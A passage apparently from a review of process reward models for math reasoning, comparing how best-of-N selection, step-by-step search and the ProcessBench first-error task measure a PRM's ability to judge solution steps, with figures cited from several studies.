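Search raises Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by more than twice as many points as Qwen2.5-7B's, but it removes the same share of each model's mistakes. Depending on the measure, a researcher could argue that PRMs transfer better to Llama or that model family makes no difference. Neither measure shows whether the PRM judged the steps correctly.

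Choosing among solutions also hides scoring errors that the first-error task would expose. Suppose a PRM scores all of an unfamiliar generator's steps too low, giving the worst step of a right solution 0.45 and the worst step of a wrong one 0.30. Best-of-N still picks the right solution, but at a threshold of 0.5 the first-error task would count the PRM's judgment as a failure, because it flagged a step in a right solution. The reverse can happen with the older PRMs that judge a solution mostly by its last step.

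Hu and colleagues found that best-of-N requires little knowledge of individual steps. They trained a version of their PRM only on complete solutions, with no labels for intermediate steps. With Qwen2-VL-7B as the generator, best-of-8 scored 59.8 with this version, compared with 61.5 for the full PRM and 53.8 for a single answer. When the PRM instead chose among eight continuations at every step, the version without step labels scored 55.1 and the full PRM scored 61.2. Step-by-step search is therefore the better test of whether a PRM can judge unfinished solutions, although the PRM still only needs to rank the options.

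The PRM trained on PRM800K shows most clearly that a PRM can do well on ProcessBench and still be poor at choosing among solutions. Of the five PRMs in the grid, it ranks second on ProcessBench but last on average at best-of-N. Skywork-PRM-1.5B scores 20 points lower on ProcessBench but ranks first or second at best-of-N, depending on the set of problems. Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 results show a similar but smaller reversal.

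Search results still broadly agree with the step benchmarks. Liu and colleagues plotted search accuracy on MATH against Zhang and colleagues' measurements of how well the PRMs judge steps. They found a positive relation and fitted it as Y = 7.66 log(X) + 44.31. The curve flattens, so each further improvement in judging steps brings a smaller improvement in search. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the only PRM that never lost to a vote in the grid, is also the best of the five at finding first errors. The RLHFlow and Math-Shepherd PRMs, which did badly with both Llama and Qwen generators, score near the bottom on ProcessBench.

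Chen and colleagues' mathematics PRM gained less over a majority vote when the generator was stronger. Its average gain was 4.7 points with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 2.4 with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 1.1 with the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Zhou and colleagues found that prompted verifiers miss more of the mistakes that strong generators make, which could explain the shrinking gains. Another possible explanation is that when a strong model fails on a problem, it may tend to fail in every sample, leaving no correct solution to choose.
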